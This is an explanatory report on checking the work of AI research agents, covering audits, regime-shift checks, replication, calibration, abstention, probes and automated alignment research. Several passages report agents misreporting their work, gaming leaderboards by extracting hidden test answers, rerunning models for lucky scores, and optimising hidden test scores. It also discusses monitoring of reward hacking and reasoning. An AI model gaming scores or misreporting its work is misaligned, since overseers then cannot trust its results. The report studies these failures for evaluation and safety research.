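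AutoResearchEval can't show how much unfamiliarity contributes to these failures. All the tasks came from published papers, and agents could search the web during the open-ended ones. One agent found the paper its task came from and wrote down the method, but then used a different one. Some of the older papers may also have been in the models' training data. The failures do show that agents misreport their own work even on questions that someone has already answered.

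Comparing the report with the code should work just as well on an unfamiliar problem, because it doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Other parts of the judging may not work as well. In several of the published examples, the judge faulted an agent for measuring something other than the quantity in the original paper, and a question nobody has answered has no original paper to compare with.

### What an audit of the files costs

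Tracing numbers with software takes almost no time once someone has written the program. An AI judge takes longer. Fei and colleagues allowed theirs up to 90 minutes per run, or three and a half hours when it needed to repeat long calculations, while an expert might spend days on the same files. But a skilled person then has to spend time checking the judge's flags, which include 138 false alarms for every 807 real flaws.

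Nobody yet has good evidence of how much an AI auditor helps a human reviewer. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which eight machine-learning researchers looked for errors planted in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had an audit agent. Such a small trial can detect only a very large effect. If all four people with the audit agent found a given error and only one of the other four did, the difference would still not be statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.14).

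An outsider can't audit files that the developer doesn't release. An agent that controls its own logs could also leave things out, and comparing the paper with the remaining files wouldn't reveal the omission. A harness that records every command automatically, somewhere the agent can't edit, reduces this risk. In laboratory science, even accurate files can mislead if they record a reading from a contaminated sample.

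### Right answers with wrong explanations

An honest, complete record can still support a false explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this with a simulated particle detector buried in ice. The agents had to find a way to tell electrons from muons, their heavier relatives, by the arrival times of the light each particle produces. Both particles move through the ice faster than light does, so they emit a cone of light called Cherenkov radiation.

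A muon travels in a straight line, and the short stretch of its path whose cone points at the detector produces a sharp burst of early light. Scattered light and light from secondary particles arrive later. An electron quickly sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds with no sharp burst at the start. One quantity that captures this difference is the early fraction:

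f(W) = (number of photons that arrive within W of the first photon) / (total number of photons)

With W set to 1 nanosecond, the early fraction is larger for muons than for electrons. At a distance of 10 metres, it averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons in three of the agents' own simulations.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the problem five times with each of four prompts:

- **Open-ended:** the agent received the question and the simulator, and chose its own distances between 10 and 25 metres.
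- **Structured:** the agent had to plan its graphs, run simulations at 10, 20 and 25 metres, revise the graphs, list what could be wrong, and only then draw conclusions.
- **Formula supplied:** the agent received the early fraction and the physics behind it, and had to test them.
- **Misleading background:** the agent received two claims about the physics, one of them false, and had to compare two possible measures.

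Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried each prompt once. The table shows how often the result held up on the agent's own data but the explanation did not.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Structured | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

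The conference abstract for *Position* counts four of the eight Gemini runs. The full paper puts one Gemini run in a separate category because the result itself failed when Eulig recalculated it from the agent's data.

All three open-ended failures involved the same mistake. The agents correctly suspected that early light mattered, but measured the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's own time range rather than in a fixed time window. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, a strong separation. The agents explained that the compact electron shower concentrates its light at the start. By 25 metres, both averages were 0.51 and the measure no longer separated the particles.

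The measure was responding to the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With so many photons, an electron event is likely to include a few very late ones, which stretch its time range. Suppose 113 photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives at 80. The first quarter of the range is then 20 nanoseconds long and contains 99 per cent of the photons, even without an early burst. At 25 metres, both kinds of event had only about four photons, so the difference disappeared.

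All three agents noticed that the separation faded with distance and honestly limited their claims to match, but the explanation was still wrong. Someone who believed it might design a detector around a burst of early electron light that doesn't exist.

The study is good evidence that this failure happens, but it does not show how often. It covers one simulated problem, and Eulig alone decided which explanations were wrong, though the released data let others check the numbers. The structured prompt seems to have helped Claude partly because four of its five agents gave up on timing and used a different measure, such as the number of photons. The same prompt did not prevent the failure in either Gemini model.

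### Testing an explanation where it should fail

Eulig proposes two checks. The regime-shift check tests an explanation in a different regime, meaning a different range of conditions such as distance or energy. It has four steps:

1. Write down the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Turn the explanation into a prediction with a clear direction, for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to support it.
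3. Find data for that condition in the run record, or run one new simulation.
4. Compare the data with the prediction. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone relies on it.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that the arrival times of light from electrons would be more spread out than those from muons at every distance. In the data the agent already had, the spread at 10 metres was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons, as predicted. At 20 metres, it was 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so the prediction failed.

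This check needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy source of data for the new condition. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the check can work on a new problem. It would have been useful in the invented ecosystem described earlier, where an agent's equation failed just outside the range the agent had tested.

It can't catch the three open-ended failures, because those agents claimed only that their measure worked at short distances. Eulig uses recomputation for these. The checker takes a measure already known to capture the effect, calculates it from the agent's own data, and sees whether the result agrees with the agent's explanation. The 1-nanosecond early fraction was about twice as large for muons as for electrons at 10 metres, which contradicts the claim that electrons produce the sharper burst.

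Recomputation takes even fewer resources, since it needs no new data. But someone must already know the right measure, so it is of little use for new discoveries. It suits replications and tests in well-understood areas.

The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven wrong explanations, and recomputation flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the failures, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would work on new cases. Neither check can prove an explanation true, because a false one may happen to predict correctly under every condition anyone tries.

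A true explanation can also fail the regime-shift check if the new data are too noisy. The 1-nanosecond early fraction was larger for muons in every simulation at 10, 17 and 20 metres, but at 25 metres the order was reversed in 11 of 26. Each of those 26 simulations had 50 events with only a handful of photons. A checker who ran one of them would have rejected the correct explanation about 42 per cent of the time. Even with some 500 events for each particle, the averages at 25 metres were 0.428 and 0.418, too close to tell apart.

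One of Eulig's cases has this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from the misleading background, called the spread of arrival times a robust sign of a muon, even though its simulation at 25 metres showed a larger spread for electrons. The check flagged the claim. But when Eulig combined many simulations, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres. The agent was wrong to ignore its contrary result, but that result was probably a fluke. Step 3 should therefore include enough data to detect the predicted difference, which may take far more than one extra run.

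The difficulty of a regime shift depends on the subject. In a simulation, it means changing a setting. In medicine, it may mean another trial with a new group of patients, and for a claim about a single past event, there may be no second condition to test. If an agent's explanation is too vague to predict anything, the check stops at step 2. That result is useful because it shows that the paper hasn't yet made a testable claim.

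### Problems with withheld answers

Another approach is to test the agent before trusting it, using problems whose answers the testers know and the agent does not. Eulig's open-ended prompt was such a test. None of the five Claude agents chose the early fraction as its main measure, but all five used it correctly when given the formula. They could carry out the analysis but lacked the idea for it, and a test that supplied the method would not have revealed this.

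The withheld answer must be absent from both the training data and the web. The invented worlds described earlier meet this condition by construction, as do the unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used. Twelve members of that team also predicted the outcomes beforehand, which makes it harder to claim in hindsight that the result was obvious. AutoResearchEval withheld the answers from its prompts, but most of those answers were already public.

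Matching a withheld answer doesn't prove that the research was sound. In one AutoResearchEval run on historical texts, the agent reported that it had cross-checked its analysis against a catalogue of 44 passages, but its code had produced no such catalogue. An automated grader that compared the conclusion with the published one still gave the run full marks. A grader can also mark down a good answer, since an open-ended question may have several and the grader may recognise only one.

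These tests take a lot of expert time, because someone has to do the original research, keep it private, and grade the agent's version. Once the paper is public, the question is no longer safe to use with later models. The number of questions therefore tends to be small, which limits what a good score can show. If an agent succeeds on all 20 withheld questions, its true failure rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

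A withheld-answer test also measures the agent rather than the accuracy of a particular paper. An agent that did well on 20 questions about particle detectors may still be wrong on the twenty-first, and its record is even weaker evidence of how it will do on a question in economics. If a question is unfamiliar to everyone, there is no known answer to withhold, so testers can only use questions that seem similar and have known answers.

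### Independent replication

The most general check is to have someone else redo the work. The easiest version is to rerun the agent's code, which reveals invented results and manual steps but repeats any mistake in the code. In one AutoResearchEval run, the agent calculated the error of a weather forecast and divided by the number of latitudes in the grid instead of the number of longitudes. It reported an error of 37.9 metres in the height of a pressure level, when the correct figure was about 26.9. Rerunning the code would have produced 37.9 again, but a person who wrote a new program from the description of the method would probably have noticed the difference.

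Collecting new data catches a different problem, which is that a result may change when the simulation is repeated. At 10 metres, the spread of arrival times was larger for muons in some of Eulig's simulations and larger for electrons in others, with the order reversed in 10 of 25. An agent that ran only one simulation could have reported either result in good faith, but a few repetitions would have shown that the measure was unreliable.

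The strictest kind of replication gives a new team only the question and compares its conclusions with the original ones. This can expose a bad choice of method, but it takes as much work as the original project and works only if the second team doesn't share the first one's blind spots. Eulig's three open-ended agents worked separately and made the same mistake, so asking another copy of the model to replicate the study could easily have produced a false confirmation. (Repeated runs of one model can still help measure its uncertainty.) A different company's model may be better, though it can still share a mistaken prior. A human specialist is more likely to have a different prior.

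Replication is hardest for the research that needs it most. Only one laboratory may have a suitable instrument, or an experiment may take years. Agents can also write papers much faster than people can replicate the results. One sensible compromise is to run quick checks on every paper and save full replication for results that other work will depend on.

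## Warning signs in the model's confidence, consistency and internal activity

Auditing and replication usually start after the agent has finished, and by then it may have spent days and thousands of dollars on a problem it couldn't handle. With an earlier warning, a researcher could take over, narrow the question or plan a stricter check. Possible warnings include low stated confidence, disagreement between a model's answers to the same question, and unusual activity inside the network.

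### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

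ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of the group that is correct, and c_b is the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right. Confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and matches accuracy in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

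A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on unfamiliar problems. Suppose 90 per cent of the questions in a test are familiar to a model, and it answers 95 per cent of those correctly but only 45 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. If it always states 90 per cent confidence, its calibration error is zero, because its overall accuracy is also 90 per cent. Yet it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the unfamiliar questions.

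Kadavath and others (2022) found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which confidence expressed in words worked poorly and generalised badly. Its own experiment tested the more basic ability to decline a question the model can't answer.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means not giving a direct answer, for example by saying "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption or asking for a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention, along with others that had answers. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The team made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the background information that came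 before them.

The models usually abstained when a question had no known answer, but did much worse when it had a false premise or lacked essential information. Model size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The good result on unknown answers is less relevant to research than it seems, because an agent working on an open problem is given a question already known to be unanswered and has to judge whether it can find the answer.

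Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24 per cent. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made answers more accurate. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

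The likely cause is the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs w points, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − w(1 − p) points from answering. That is better than abstaining only when:

p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect the reward. They didn't retrain a model with a different reward, but they tested a family of models released at successive stages of training, and abstention dropped at the stage that rewarded automatically checked answers.

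All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The two reasoning models had to answer after a fixed amount of thinking, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the team varied its reasoning effort. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention and only slightly increased refusals of answerable questions, so part of the problem seems to be the models' default behaviour.

### Asking for missing information

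More recent models have similar trouble in longer tasks. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators remove or obscure several necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks. In one task, the agent is told to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database but not what "quick" means. The agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied a detail only when asked about it.

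The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved at least once in three tries, and how well it asked for help.

| Agent | Task type | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
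| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

The agents judged when to ask better than the fall in solved tasks suggests, because they could solve a task only if they obtained every missing detail. An agent with an independent 61 per cent chance of obtaining each of four details would obtain all four only 14 per cent of the time. Even so, most agents obtained well under half of the missing details.

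GPT-5.4 seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. This resembles the behaviour of the research agents that named a serious flaw in their own papers but kept the conclusion.

Warnings that come before the work begins are also limited. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61 per cent of the missing details in a database task when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it could just read the task. Most of the gaps became visible only after the agent had started work.

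### Disagreement between repeated answers

Instead of relying on what a model says about itself, researchers can ask it the same question several times. If the answers conflict, at least some are wrong. The best-known version of this method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal described in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
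2. A language model groups the answers that have the same meaning.
3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula is:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 give H ≈ 1.03, and ten different answers give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong. The method was designed for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and not for mistakes that a model makes every time.

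Later work suggests that consistent mistakes are common. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that interpret images. When the task was to click on a target, a second call to the same model repeated 64 to 83 per cent of the errors. Checking whether two answers disagreed caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors when GPT-6.1 gave both answers, but 14 when a different model gave the second.

Using a second model is therefore better, but different models can share a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on visual reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failing models did so for the same reason, such as missing an important visual cue. They may still have given different wrong answers, so an alarm triggered by disagreement could have caught some of these errors.

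Repeating questions is more useful when a model has an ability but uses it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

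Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will be right on all of four independent tries only 89 per cent of the time. The questions also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong. All five top models solved every family at least once, so their failures were lapses rather than missing abilities. But an agent with a wrong idea about an unfamiliar problem may never produce the right answer, however often it tries.

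Semantic entropy is also hard to apply to research projects. Ten runs of the six-day project that Kirgis and colleagues set would use up to $30,000 of model credit, compared with $3,000 for one. Comparing ten research plans before any work starts would be cheaper, but plans can agree because the models share the same tendencies. Models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses when given the same paper, and the agents studying the particle detector independently made the same mistake. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because an open-ended question may have several good plans.

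### Distance from familiar problems

As a network processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. A distance-based detector checks whether the activations for a new problem are far from those for a collection of familiar ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The vector x holds the new problem's activations, and μ is the average vector for the familiar problems. Σ is the covariance matrix of the familiar problems' activations, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The detector flags a problem if D is above a threshold, such as the value that only 5 per cent of familiar problems exceed.

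The covariance matrix lets the detector flag unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but D is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because one activation is rarely high when the other is low. In principle, this could help detect a research problem that combines familiar parts in a new way.

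The detector needs a representative collection of familiar problems, but outsiders can't take one from the training data of most commercial models, and they usually can't see the activations either. The calculation also needs many examples. If each vector has 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million separate values. With fewer than 4,096 examples, Σ has no inverse, so the detector must use an approximation.

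The method also fails when the rule has changed but the problem looks the same, as in the experiment with shuffled labels. Chauhan's altered worlds have the same descriptions as the ordinary ones, so a detector could not tell them apart from the descriptions alone. The agent would have to collect data before its activations could reflect the difference.

### Probes and translations of internal activity

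A probe is a small classifier that learns to read something specific from a model's activations. To build one for errors, researchers collect activations from many answers and label each answer right or wrong. A simple probe then estimates the probability of an error as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the vector of activations, and training fits the weights w and the constant b to the labelled answers. If w·x + b is 2, the estimated probability is 88 per cent. A probe requires almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

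A probe could detect internal signs of uncertainty even when a model answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. But cheating may leave a clearer internal sign than an honest mistake does. If a model applies the inverse-square law where it doesn't hold, its activations may look much the same as they do where it holds.

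A probe also has its own training distribution, and an unfamiliar problem may fall outside that too. Kadavath and others trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and others found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset failed to generalise to others. Both studies used much weaker models than those of late 2026, and mostly short questions, but they are still a good reason to test a probe on new kinds of problem before relying on it.

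A newer method translates activations into ordinary text, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction earns a higher reward.

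In some tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model's activations indicated it was being tested, though it hadn't written this. The same tool might expose unwritten doubt about a research problem. But a fluent description could be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

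In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team and described an increasingly urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activations directly. The team wants this monitoring mainly to catch misaligned behaviour, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar problems.

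Lindsey also explains why reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in written reasoning may therefore be less visible in newer models.

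### Unusual topics, unusual methods and wrong answers

A detector may be good at identifying unusual problems but poor at predicting wrong answers. An agent that sequences the genes of an obscure worm has an unusual topic, but the standard method may still work. The agents that proved famous conjectures sometimes combined methods in unusual ways and got correct results. An agent that reports the textbook law of drag in a world with altered physics is wrong, even though its topic and method are ordinary.

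Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, of which 200 have unusual topics. It fails on 40 per cent of the unusual tasks and 15 per cent of the others, which gives 80 failures on unusual topics and 120 on ordinary ones. A perfect detector of unusual topics would flag all 200 unusual tasks, including 120 on which the agent succeeded, and would miss the 120 failures on ordinary topics, which are 60 per cent of all failures. The flags would still help in deciding which tasks to check more closely.

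The signals also appear at different times. An unusual topic may be visible in the task description, but an unusual method appears only when the agent makes or changes its plan. A wrong answer may not be detectable until the agent or someone else runs another experiment. A warning system for research would therefore need to keep checking throughout the work.

Results from short questions may not carry over to this kind of continuous checking. Suppose a detector has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent. Over 92 steps, the average length of a run in AutoResearchEval, it would raise at least one false alarm about 60 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems.

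Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether the whole project is sound. Because small risks of error add up over many steps, an agent could be well calibrated on every decision and still produce a paper that is probably wrong. It could also make every decision correctly but never consider the one experiment that would have refuted its explanation.

### A benchmark that rewards asking for help

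Feng and Liu propose a benchmark that would test whether agents recognise research-task descriptions outside their training distribution. An agent would score higher for referring the problem to a person than for giving a confident wrong answer. They think an agent that reports that a problem is beyond it and offers three tentative approaches would be far more useful than one that always sounds sure.

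Nobody appears to have published such a benchmark for unfamiliar research tasks. HiL-Bench is the closest, but it tests whether agents notice missing, unclear or contradictory instructions in programming work. Benchmarks for research agents often score only the finished work. *ARE-bench* (2026), for example, gives an agent a request and files from a real research project, then marks its results against a checklist. The agent cannot ask the researcher a question first.

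A score for asking must discourage agents from asking about everything. HiL-Bench combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of missing details that the agent obtains:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five missing details has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, so its combined score is only 14.5 per cent.

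A research benchmark could instead deduct points for taking up the researcher's time. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and asking for help loses k points, an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below (w − k) / (1 + w). With w = 4 and k = 0.5, that threshold is 70 per cent. An agent can follow this rule only if its confidence is reasonably well calibrated, and Feng and Liu also see calibration as a prerequisite.

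Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of missing details it obtained. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25 per cent chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. However, the team used only 30 test tasks of each type, and both types had the same kinds of missing detail and a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

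No colleague has the answer to an unsolved research problem, but an agent may still need to ask whether an assumption is reasonable, whether a negative result is convincing, or whether to stop. A benchmark would need experts to judge those questions, and its designers would have to establish which tasks are unfamiliar to each model. Invented worlds would ensure unfamiliarity, because the designers choose the rules. But an altered world can have the same description as an ordinary one, so the benchmark would have to let agents begin work and ask for help when the evidence stops making sense.

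## AI-produced alignment research and the lack of a true test

Researchers usually check a result against a formal statement, a withheld answer, a fresh experiment or something similar. Alignment research often has nothing suitable to check against. It tries to make AI models do what their developers intend, and to establish whether they will keep doing so. This matters most for a powerful model with a real opportunity to cause serious harm, and nobody can safely give a model that opportunity to test it.

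Researchers therefore study proxies that they can measure safely. They may tempt a model to lie in an invented scenario, train a flaw into a small model and then try to remove it, or look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. Someone then has to judge how well these results apply to a more capable model in a situation with real stakes. A regime-shift check would help, but creating the new regime is too dangerous.

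Good behaviour in current models is only a partial guide to how future models will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. An earlier essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, warns that success on "easy mode" might not carry over to "hard mode". It also proposes building an automated alignment researcher that can help with the rest of the problem, a more modest goal than solving it all at once. Agents were doing parts of that researcher's job by 2026.

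### Progress on problems with a score

Agents have done best on alignment problems that have a numerical score to improve. The forum writer frmsaul gives jailbreak resistance as an example in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). It is much harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced one such study on 14 April. It concerns a problem that people may face one day, which is how to supervise AI models that know more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, so the strong model has to learn from it without copying them. The score is the performance gap recovered:

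PGR = (a_student − a_weak) / (a_strong − a_weak)

Here a_weak is the weak model's accuracy, a_student is the strong model's accuracy after training under weak supervision, and a_strong is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 75 and 80 per cent, the strong model has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

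The score of 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on those questions. Some trained a model from many random starting points, picked the luckiest, and used it to train the next. Others worked out the hidden answers to the five questions they were least sure about. They changed one prediction at a time, and if the score rose, the new prediction was right.

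Two other tasks, in mathematics and programming, were so easy to exploit that the team excluded them from the main search. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's supervision unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

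The study used "generalise" in three senses. The preference test included questions from collections that the agents had not trained on, but the agents could still see their scores on those questions. A harder test applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, with new settings but otherwise unchanged. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked in mathematics but failed in programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were worse there.

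The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system to try a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The method estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's prediction, and trains on the corrected labels. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The team tried only one way of asking the model for its predictions and suspects that a better one might have worked.

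A method can pass a test on new data and still be unsound. In mathematics and programming, methods that exploited a quirk of the data also scored well on the harder problems set aside for testing, because those problems had the same quirk.

### Ten known failures and 28 human researchers

In Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The researchers chose failures that already have public benchmarks, including deception, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and saw each method's score.

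For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80, 50 and 20 per cent of three gaps gives 43 per cent overall, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure.

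For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety were given up to eight hours and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 per cent, but this compares the average of the agents' best methods from several runs with the average of all six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, and both had the same central idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

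The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The study is much stronger evidence that agents can cheaply search many known approaches than that they have better ideas than humans. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one published technique.

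The tests of generalisation were stronger than in April:

- **A hidden benchmark:** the agents never saw this benchmark or its scores. For power seeking it was a new set of text-adventure games, and for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) it was a new format in which the model uses tools. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Simulated conversations:** an AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to the model for up to five turns, using a tool called Petri. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation.
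- **Larger models:** the team applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements on the hidden benchmark remained.

In each case, "generalise" means that the trained model did better than the untrained one, so some of the misbehaviour may remain. The conversation tests also relied on the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge. The largest models tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

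Safety training can make a model less useful, so the team rejected methods that clearly reduced its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the tests used so few questions that a method could pass despite a drop of less than about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. An AI monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, none of them among the ten reported. Most were flagged because an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

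The team also tried something closer to the long-term plan of having one generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive for a method using only about 2,400 training examples. But here the agent was optimising the score from the simulated conversations, so that score was no longer an independent test.

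### Raising the score without doing the research

An agent's score can rise even as it loses interest in the research question. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three projects in which groups of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. To see what an agent was trying to do, the team copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy about its work. A judge model then rated how well the agent's goal matched the researcher's, from 0 to 100. The copy's answers could be false, but the team could also compare them with the agent's submissions.

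In one project, the agents had to teach a model made-up groups of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the work had gone well. The questioning revealed three problems, none of which ruined the overall result. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had started optimising the hidden test score directly. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance.

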